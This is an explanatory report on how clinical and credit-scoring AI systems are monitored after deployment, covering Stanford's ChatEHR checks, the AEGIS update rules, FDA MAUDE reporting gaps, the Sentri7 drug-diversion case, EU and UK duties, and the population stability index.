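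Clinicians can also mark an automation's output as right or wrong, and staff add these judgments to the benchmark. This keeps the benchmark current, but if clinicians mostly comment on outputs that look wrong, difficult cases will accumulate and the score could fall even if the model hasn't changed. Reporting the score on the original cases separately would avoid this.

One of Stanford's generative tools screens inpatients for those who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians respond to its suggestions with options such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant", according to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from the software vendor Censinet. If too many responses are "Not relevant", Stanford adjusts or retires the tool. OwnYourAI reports that the review after launch led Stanford to expand the tool's use.

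The chat window is harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. Summarising records was the most common task, so Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of sessions, split each summary into separate claims and compared the claims with the record. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it).

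That makes about 2.3 unsupported claims per summary, but a wrong appointment date raises the average as much as a wrong drug allergy. If 100 summaries contained 233 unsupported claims, two of them about allergies, doubling the allergy errors would raise the average only from 2.33 to 2.35. A useful threshold would have to be based on a separate count of dangerous errors.

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. For the chat window, they multiplied the number of users by the minutes saved and a median wage. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better care. More examinations for artery disease do not necessarily lead to fewer amputations, and Stanford's examples do not show that the monitoring itself improved patients' health. Showing that would require a comparison with similar tools that nobody monitored.

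Keyes and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They found it difficult to fit monitoring into a complex organisation whose members have conflicting priorities and define success differently. A primary care clinic, for example, might welcome a rise in referrals that a fully booked vascular clinic would consider a failure. They also acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with limited resources.

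### Choosing a response to an alarm

When an alarm goes off, a hospital should first find the cause, because the right response depends on it. But *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing the next step according to the level of risk, so a hospital may have to suspend a dangerous tool before it knows what went wrong.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
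|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs are missing, late or in different units | Wrong scores from before the repair remain in patients' records |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well but its probabilities are off | Errors in the ranking remain |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | The model learns from outcomes that its own alerts altered |
| Roll back | The problem began with an update | The old version may no longer be available |
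| Restrict | Errors are concentrated in one clinic or patient group | Patients there lose any benefit from the tool |
| Retire | No repair is worth the cost | Staff may be out of practice at doing the task themselves |

Recalibration is usually the smallest change to the model. For System A, the intensive care model in Kopanitsa's study, it might raise a predicted risk from 5% to 8%. Patients would still be ranked in the same order of risk, so a hospital that needed a better ranking would have to retrain or replace the model.

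Hospitals often can't make either change themselves. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, explained to the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI-based medical devices are locked after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. A hospital that buys such a device can repair its own data feed, restrict the device or stop using it, but only the manufacturer can change the model. A hospital that rents a language model can't roll back to an old version if the provider has withdrawn it. Stanford's automations can run on different language models, so its staff could switch models after running the benchmark.

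### Rules for updates

Updates need their own rules because a new version can fix one problem and cause another. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting validation criteria in advance, documenting who approved each update, and keeping the ability to suspend the system or restore an earlier version. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the developers of Hyperscribe, an AI agent for clinicians, test every candidate version on their full benchmark before release, even if the change was meant to fix a single complaint.

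In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree on such rules with the FDA through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the criteria each must meet. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within its bounds need no further submission. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%.

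Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) say in *AEGIS* that the FDA's August 2025 guidance leaves manufacturers to work out which metrics should trigger an update or a rollback, and at what values. The EU's AI Act also allows for predetermined changes, but the EU has no approval process equivalent to the FDA's.

AEGIS, which Afdideh, Abtahi and their colleagues developed at the Karolinska Institutet, turns such a plan into rules that software can apply. The rules answer two separate questions: whether a new version may go into use, and whether the version already in use is still safe. In a test with a sepsis model, the researchers applied the following rules to each new version, in this order:

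1. Reject it if sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity has fallen more than 0.015 below that of the original model.
3. Approve it with conditions if the new data show moderate drift.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm went off when the version already in use performed badly on new data that had also drifted severely.

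### How AEGIS performed

The sepsis test used public intensive care records from two hospitals. The researchers retrained the model ten times and evaluated each version on the same 4,067 patients. The first five updates added data from the same hospital, and AEGIS approved them all. The researchers designed the other five to produce particular decisions.

| Version | Change in the data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision |
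|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from the second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

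An update can do a lot of damage without changing the AUROC much, so a manufacturer that checked only the AUROC could have released version 10. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, version 9 would have caught 824 and version 10 only 428, yet the AUROC fell by just 0.007. The corrupted data had made the model much less likely to flag patients, although it still ranked them almost as well as before.

The decision to approve version 8 is harder to defend. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the original model's and also lower than that of version 7, which went to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that, without the part of AEGIS that handles the alarm, version 8 would have gone to review too. They argue that the case for replacing the version in use is stronger when that version is at risk. That may be true, but a hospital that urgently needs a replacement still has to know whether it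 is good enough, and a brief clinical review would be a reasonable precaution.

A second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers measured the overlap between the model's outline *A* and an expert's outline *B* with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The score is 1 if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. On the fixed test set, the average score rose to 0.742 by version 7, when the training data covered 1,350 patients. The next five versions each had more training data but scored only 0.698 to 0.723, so AEGIS rejected them all.

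During the same period, version 11 scored higher than version 7 on newly arriving scans (0.931 compared with 0.892). Some of the new scans may have been easier, but the model may also have been getting better at outlining tumours in the new patients and worse in the original ones. If most of a hospital's future patients resemble the new ones, the rule would keep the wrong version in use. Somebody has to check from time to time whether the fixed test set still represents the patients the hospital treats.

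The rule for the brain tumour model also doesn't account for chance. Version 8 scored 0.019 below version 7, while scores for individual patients had a standard deviation of about 0.31. With 200 test patients, the standard error of each version's average would be about 0.02. Comparing both versions on the same scans is more precise than this figure suggests, but a rule that rejects any decline will sometimes reject a good update.

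Afdideh and colleagues also tested whether the drift detector could tell the two hospitals apart without any engineered data. The detector compares 34 inputs with a reference group. The drift score appears to be the share of inputs that have changed significantly, since the published values match fractions of 34 (0.412 is 14 out of 34).

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, second hospital | Batches above the threshold of 0.30 |
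|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

None of the 100 batches from the first hospital exceeded the threshold at any batch size. But a unit with 100 admissions a month would have to collect data for about five months before it could reliably detect a difference as large as the one between these hospitals. The score also rises with the number of patients even when the difference between the hospitals stays the same, so large and small hospitals should not use the same threshold. The first hospital's batches were random samples from one dataset, so this test would not reveal false alarms that ordinary seasonal changes could cause.

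The tests show that the software applies its rules as intended, except in the odd case of version 8. The tests were retrospective, and Afdideh and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire stay, so it could not have made predictions in real time. AEGIS does not directly detect concept drift, and the researchers did not measure how much staff time the system would require.

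### How many hospitals really monitor their models

According to a widely quoted figure, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. The figure probably comes from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey on information technology, because Chang and colleagues report that 58% of hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of the predictive models in their electronic records after deployment. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the association's 2024 survey and found a lower share, 53.3%, probably in part because it also counted hospitals whose models were not built into the records system.

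Both figures cover only hospitals that used predictive models, which were about 76% of the hospitals in Everson and colleagues' analysis. Roughly 41% of all hospitals therefore monitored most or all of their models.

A model counted as "monitored" could also have been checked very little. The person who knew most about the hospital's IT estimated what proportion of its predictive models had undergone "postimplementation monitoring" with local data. A hospital that checked its models once a year could honestly have answered "all", and some hospitals do about that much. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything" and said the first improvement was a yearly check. Most institutions in the study used ad hoc methods.

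The survey's monitoring question covered only predictive models, although 31.5% of hospitals were already using generative AI in their records systems. Hospitals that monitored some, few or none of their predictive models were about as likely to use generative AI (39.4%) as those that monitored most or all of them (40.4%).

### The workload at Inova and Mount Sinai

Large health systems have far more AI tools than the 12 deployments Stanford monitors. Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI use cases and developed about a third of them itself.

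Suppose Inova's staff spent four hours a quarter reviewing each feature. For 70 features, that would take 1,120 hours a year. After another year of growth at the current rate, Inova would have 214 features, and reviewing them would take about 3,400 hours a year, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. These figures don't include time spent investigating alarms.

Inova used to track its AI in Word documents and spreadsheets. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so staff couldn't easily compare them. Inova then helped the company Signal 1 develop a shared platform. At first, staff chose data connections and measures separately for every tool. Now they start from a standard set for each type of AI, which Inova's chief data and AI officer says covers about 95% of what they need. Adding tools to the monitoring module took six to eight weeks. The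 95% estimate comes from an organization that helped develop the platform, and it doesn't measure whether the platform catches more failures.

Mount Sinai already has a team that tests higher-risk tools before use and monitors them afterwards. It is trying the platform on four very different technologies to see whether the platform can match the team's process with less work. This is a better test of the platform because it can be compared with that process.

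### Who should pay for monitoring

Small hospitals may not have a data scientist. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations where a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model, but it says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) also identifies unequal capacity to govern AI as one of four critical gaps in US hospitals.

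The objection to requiring more monitoring is that the money could pay for nurses or equipment instead, and nobody has measured how much harm monitoring prevents. Relying on existing incident reports would be cheaper, but those depend on a clinician, patient or relative noticing that something went wrong. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that incident reporting systems have difficulty detecting AI risks.

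Sharing the work would save time. Suppose a thorough evaluation of one tool takes 200 hours a year, so that fifty hospitals doing it separately would need 10,000 hours. If one group did the common analysis in 200 hours and each hospital spent another 20 on local checks, the total would be 1,200. For language models, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring abilities that many tools share instead of monitoring every task separately. A decline in summarising, for example, might affect both discharge letters and referral notes. Hospitals could compare results without sharing patient data or models, but they would need to record their use of language models in a standard way, and nobody has yet settled the thresholds.

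The vendor is an obvious choice for the common analysis. It knows the software, can compare results across many customers, and is often the only one that can fix a locked model. But it has an interest in favourable results. Epic rated its first sepsis model much higher than Michigan did, partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Hospitals that let vendors monitor their own products should therefore agree on definitions beforehand and have someone independent check a sample of the results.

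Each hospital has to do some of the work itself. Mayo's imaging algorithm stopped running because a scan series there was renamed, and Stanford improved its artery disease programme by changing its own workflow. Epic's second sepsis model needed a different threshold at each health system to catch the same share of cases. A small hospital could leave the statistics to a vendor or a registry and still count missing inputs, check whether flagged patients get follow-up care, and name a person who can switch the tool off. If it can't do even that for a tool that influences treatment, it probably shouldn't use the tool.

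## Medical device regulators: from incident reports to performance data

A fault that one hospital sees once a year may be common across the country, so regulators collect reports from everyone who uses a device. In the United States, the FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. According to the FDA's page *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year, about devices of every kind.

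### How a report reaches MAUDE

Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug and she ends up in intensive care. A nurse tells the hospital's safety office, which has 10 working days to inform the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the injury to report it to the FDA, and the report appears in MAUDE after a monthly update. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives different duties for different kinds of event:

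| Event | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA |
| Serious injury | Must tell the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | May report, but has no duty to | Must tell the FDA |

Manufacturers have only five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

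The FDA therefore depends on manufacturers for nearly all its information. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* attributes about 0.5% of US reports to medical institutions and about 0.7% to voluntary reporters. But a manufacturer can report only what it has found or heard about. If doctors stop using a poor tool and nobody complains, the manufacturer and the FDA may not find out.

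### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

A nurse can see that a broken pump has stopped, and the manufacturer can take it apart, but when an AI tool misses a diagnosis, somebody has to discover the miss, connect it with the AI, and take the time to file a report. Suppose a tool contributes to 1,000 harmful misses in a year. If staff discover 30% of them, blame the AI for half of those, and report one in ten of the cases they blame on it, they file only 15 reports.

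A report about one patient can't reveal a diffuse failure such as poor calibration. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single healthy patient proves a malfunction, because one in five would be healthy even if the device were well calibrated.

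Expected errors raise a similar difficulty. A brain-haemorrhage tool with a sensitivity of 94.5%, the average in the meta-analysis of such tools, would miss about 550 of 10,000 bleeds while performing as expected. The consultancy Hardian Health argues in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* that manufacturers should have to report a missed cancer because the patient could be seriously harmed. A manufacturer could reply that a tool which misses its expected share of cancers hasn't malfunctioned. Even if manufacturers should have to report each miss, 550 separate reports would be less useful than one figure for the miss rate.

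MAUDE can't supply that figure because it doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. If one tool has 50 reports from a million uses and another has five from 10,000, the second has ten times the report rate but looks safer in MAUDE. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate or compare rates. It calls the database a "passive surveillance system" and says that a report does not in itself show that the device caused the harm.

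### What the reports about AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275 reports) accounted for 63% of them. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98% figure, since the four most-reported product codes add up to 82%. Reports are still highly concentrated, but this doesn't show that these products are unusually bad, because their manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting.

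Many of the reports lack the facts that an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing location is a particular problem for AI, because analysts can't trace errors to a local cause, such as a new scanner, without knowing where the errors happened.

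The categories can also mislead. MAUDE listed two deaths among the 943 reports, both involving the glucose monitor, but according to the reports there was no sign that the device was to blame in either case. One injury report concerned HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. A patient received a negative result but later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the false negative to a human analyst, not the software. By contrast, a system that monitors patients' vital signs remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended recipients.

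Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports for 36 of 691 devices, made up of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Among AI software sold without hardware, Hardian Health found ten product categories that had never had a report or a recall. They cover 244 devices, including 83 radiology triage products. The number of triage reports may not be exactly zero, because Babic and colleagues list two in that category.

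Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses these products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last, which seems right for products that radiologists use every day and that have known error rates. Other manufacturers show that reporting is possible. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported small problems more than 90 times, and all were resolved without a recall.

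Recalls offer a rough test of whether reports give any warning. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%), but only 22 of the 826 with neither (2.7%). A report or notice is therefore a sign of trouble, but half of the 43 recalled devices had neither, so a regulator who watched only these sources would have missed them. The sources probably give even less warning than this, because Ren and colleagues counted every report up to August 2024, including any that arrived after the recall.

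Manufacturers do find diagnostic errors in other ways. TechTarget describes a study in which 60 of 950 AI devices had 182 recalls between them, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors.

### The thefts at Erlanger

Erlanger Baroness Hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses AI software called Sentri7 to detect drug diversion, the theft of controlled drugs by staff. Such software compares the records of electronic medicine cabinets with patients' health records and flags discrepancies for staff to investigate. Around the end of June 2025, colleagues noticed a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and the hospital fired him. He later admitted that he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations since March, at first once or twice a week and eventually every day. HealthDay (2026) reported the case in June.

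The hospital reviewed four months of the nurse's dispensing records and found about five occasions when Sentri7 had failed to flag missing drugs, along with other mismatches that the software should also have caught. These findings come from a Tennessee Board of Nursing order that the nurse signed to settle the case against him.

If a nurse takes out 100 micrograms of fentanyl and records giving the patient 60 and discarding 20, a program can find the missing 20 by subtraction. But if he records discarding all 40 and pockets them instead, the records match, and software that only compares records has nothing to flag. This could explain why months of theft left only a few missed flags.

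It doesn't explain the flags that Sentri7 did miss, and accounts of why it missed them conflict. According to the nursing board's order, Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, said it has no learning phase, because at each new hospital it is trained on nine to 12 months of past data. She was speaking generally, not about Erlanger. Terri Vidals, who runs a company that works on drug diversion, suspected user error, because catching such discrepancies is the most basic thing the software does. Jacob Smith, who heads drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, could not see how the software could have missed them.

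It would help to know whether the surgery centre's records reached Sentri7, what alerts it produced, and whether anybody opened them, but none of this is public. The hospital and Wolters Kluwer both declined to discuss the case, and two state agencies said they had no further documents. It is therefore fair to say that the monitoring failed, but it is unclear whether the AI did.

In an earlier study, published in 2022, researchers ran the software on two years of data from ten hospitals. It identified all 22 nurses whom the hospitals already knew to have stolen drugs, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Testing on known thieves also leaves out anyone whom neither people nor software ever caught.

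No reporting duty covered the apparent failure. Hospitals have to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about stolen drugs, but those reports are confidential and don't have to mention software. 24x7 Magazine notes that US law excludes some administrative software from the definition of a medical device. Even if Sentri7 counted as a device, FDA rules would not have required Erlanger to report a malfunction that caused no death or serious injury. Robotaxi operators, by comparison, have to report certain crashes to a federal regulator. The case became public only because Tennessee's health department included the nursing board's order in a routine release of disciplinary records.

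According to HealthDay, about 700 hospitals use the Sentri7 family of programs, which can include the drug-diversion software. If another of these hospitals has the same fault, its staff can't learn from any official source what happened at Erlanger.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting for reports

To learn how often a device fails, a regulator needs data on all its uses, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. Collecting this data is called active surveillance. The FDA can already order it for particular devices, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The American Hospital Association replied that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive".

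Babic and colleagues propose a moderate reform in which manufacturers would send the FDA an update every three months if they had significantly changed a device's training data or if the conditions of its use had changed. The update could also cover performance, including whether similar patients get similar results. The FDA would then learn of gradual changes that are not incidents, but only those the manufacturer knows about.

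In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Such a device may accept any question and answer the same question differently each time. Many also depend on another company's language model. The National Law Review points out that an update to that model could change the device's performance even if the device's manufacturer changed nothing.

The paper proposes judging risk by what the device does and what could happen if it is wrong. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, gives examples. Calculating a patient's risk of heart disease is less risky than telling her to go to an emergency department, and acting without supervision is riskier still. Among devices that act unsupervised, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

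Testing before approval would resemble a doctor's training. The device would first undergo benchmark tests, comparable to board exams. The manufacturer would then show that it works in clinical conditions, for instance by running it silently (without its output affecting care), by having clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or, for the riskiest devices, by conducting a randomised trial.

The paper considers three ways to monitor a system after approval: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for signs of declining performance. Stanford already does the first two with ChatEHR. If the sample is large enough, reviewing real cases can reveal that patients have started asking questions the benchmark doesn't contain, which repeating the benchmark can't do.

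### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval in return for more monitoring later. The argument is that patients would get useful devices sooner, and that some problems are too rare for any reasonable test to find.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 5,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of finding no dangerous advice (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the manufacturer would need experts to read about 15,000 conversations. If the public then has 200,000 conversations with the chatbot each month, about 40 of them will contain dangerous advice, so real use produces evidence that the test would probably miss.

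But somebody has to find those 40. If clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations a month, they will find a dangerous one about every ten months, and by then about 400 people will have received dangerous advice. Reviewing the conversations of people who later needed emergency care would be quicker, but the manufacturer would need access to their medical records.

A more basic objection is that monitoring a device's accuracy, as with the sepsis alerts, doesn't show whether the device helps patients. Finding that out requires comparing them with similar patients treated without it, which is easier to arrange before every hospital has bought the device.

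Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 of those had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

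The number of publications depends heavily on how researchers count. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research for 272 of the 691 devices in their study. They accepted any publication that analysed a device's performance, while Lunde's count of 12 probably covers only the devices with registered trials. Both found little evidence on patient outcomes, which Lin and colleagues found in the FDA summaries of only three devices. Some devices don't need an outcome trial. For example, software that sharpens MRI images can be judged by the images. The lack of outcome trials is a much stronger objection to software that influences treatment.

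Most AI devices already reach the market without a clinical trial. Of the 691 devices, 668 used the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA doesn't always require independent clinical evidence for these devices. The proposed exchange would therefore lower a standard that is often already low, although generative devices might also face tests that the FDA doesn't require for others.

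Some evidence links missing clinical performance studies to recalls. In data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without such a study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices whose study information was missing, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the result is compatible with no difference.

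The FDA may not let data collected after approval make up for some uncertainty beforehand. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance also allowed this, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She adds that the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is neither guidance nor draft guidance and does not address that legal question. Comments were due by October 19, 2026.

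Earlier access seems defensible for a low-risk device, or where patients have no good alternative. Even then, the approval should expire unless the manufacturer delivers the missing evidence by a fixed date. Otherwise the manufacturer has little reason to finish a study that might force it to stop selling the device. Recalls are too slow to be the safeguard, since half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had been on the market for more than 15 months.

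### A year of data from hospitals

The FDA has also funded an attempt at active surveillance. In December 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI announced a contract with the agency to track AI devices in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data, publish the results on a public dashboard, and test selected devices in its own laboratory.

This could supply much of what MAUDE lacks. If hospitals record every use of a device, ECRI can calculate how often the device is wrong and compare hospitals. Laboratory tests can then help locate the fault. If a device does well in the laboratory but badly in one hospital, the likely cause is that hospital's data, patients or way of working.

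But hospitals will volunteer to take part, and those that do may have better data and more staff than the rest, so their results could make a device look safer than it is in a small clinic. The dashboard will also depend on the quality of the labels, which for brain-haemorrhage tools come from radiologists who have already seen the AI's answer. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and it is unclear how many of them the project will cover, though even 80 would be only about 5%.

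ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so if it starts collecting data only after that, it will not have a full year of data before spring 2028. Meanwhile, it now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems and has begun to receive them, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when an AI tool goes wrong.

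### Monitoring duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to do more than report accidents. They must have a plan for collecting data on each device after its sale, and they must write regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Reporting such increases suits AI better than reporting each case. A manufacturer would not need to file 550 reports about the expected missed bleeds, but it might have to report a rise to 900.

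Great Britain introduced very similar duties in June 2025, with the same 15-day and 10-day limits. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. They must check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight. A manufacturer can build this into the device's existing monitoring plan.

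This duty is law but does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

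| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | In force |
| Monitoring plans and incident reports under the EU's Medical Device Regulation | In force |
| Great Britain's rules on monitoring devices after sale | In force since June 2025 |
| Article 72 of the EU AI Act | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ECRI's surveillance project | Recruiting hospitals; creates no legal duty |
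| The FDA's ideas for generative AI devices | Under discussion |

European incident data are no easier to analyse than American data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searches of several regulators' databases. Researchers had to adapt their method to each database and sort many entries by hand because the naming systems have no codes for AI. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that during 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to the period when it is in real-world use, but that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

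Manufacturers will also need help from hospitals. To calculate how many bleeds its tool misses, a company needs the diagnoses of patients the tool cleared, which only the hospital has. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, to inform the provider. It doesn't specify whether hospitals must later check the patients the AI didn't flag.

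## Credit scoring when outcomes take a year or more

A bank can see whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and it then has to wait for the outcome. A credit scorecard is a model, usually a logistic regression, that gives applicants points for facts such as income and existing debts and converts the total into a probability of default. Default usually means missing three payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The wait is longer if a bank reviews a whole year's lending at once. For loans granted throughout 2025, the last outcomes arrive at the end of 2026, nearly 24 months after the first loans.

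In the meantime, banks rely on signals that arrive sooner:

| Time after the decision | What the bank checks | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month | Distribution of scores and inputs | Different applicants, or faulty data |
| Up to a month | Overrides by loan officers | Disagreement with the model |
| 3 to 6 months | Early arrears | Borrowers already in difficulty |
| 12 to 24 months | Actual defaults against predicted ones | Whether the model was accurate |

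### The population stability index

The usual measure of a change in scores is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band with the share when it developed the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the expected shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. The table works out the index for two later months.

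| Score band | Expected | March | Contribution | September | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 60% | 55% | 0.004 | 50% | 0.018 |
| High | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 10% | 0.069 |
| PSI | | | 0.06 | | 0.23 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. September's change therefore counts as small, although the share of applicants with low scores has doubled. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit these thresholds to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, and say that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

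One problem is that the thresholds are the same however many applicants there are. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bands. With ten bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time for 100 applicants, but practically never for 100,000.

Ordinary significance tests are no better for a large bank, because with so many customers they flag trivial changes, as they do with large numbers of patients. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions instead, by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the table above, the overlap with the expected distribution is 90% in March and 80% in September.

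### Why a stable population can hide a bad model

Neither the PSI nor the overlap measures accuracy, because neither uses any outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of borrowers in the low band will default, 4% in the middle and 1% in the high band, and that the bank lends to all of them. Either of the following could happen to 10,000 borrowers:

| | PSI | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
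|---|---|---|---|
| More borrowers have low scores, but each band defaults at the predicted rate | 0.23 | 610 | 610 |
| Scores stay the same, but every band defaults at twice the predicted rate | 0 | 460 | 920 |

The first case is input drift that does not harm the model's accuracy. The second is concept drift, which the PSI does not detect at all. A rise in interest rates could cause it, since borrowers would report the same incomes and debts on their applications but have less money left for repayments.

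The PSI also doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If the September shares were reversed, with 10% of applicants in the low band and 40% in the high band, the PSI would still be 0.23, even though the applicants had become safer.

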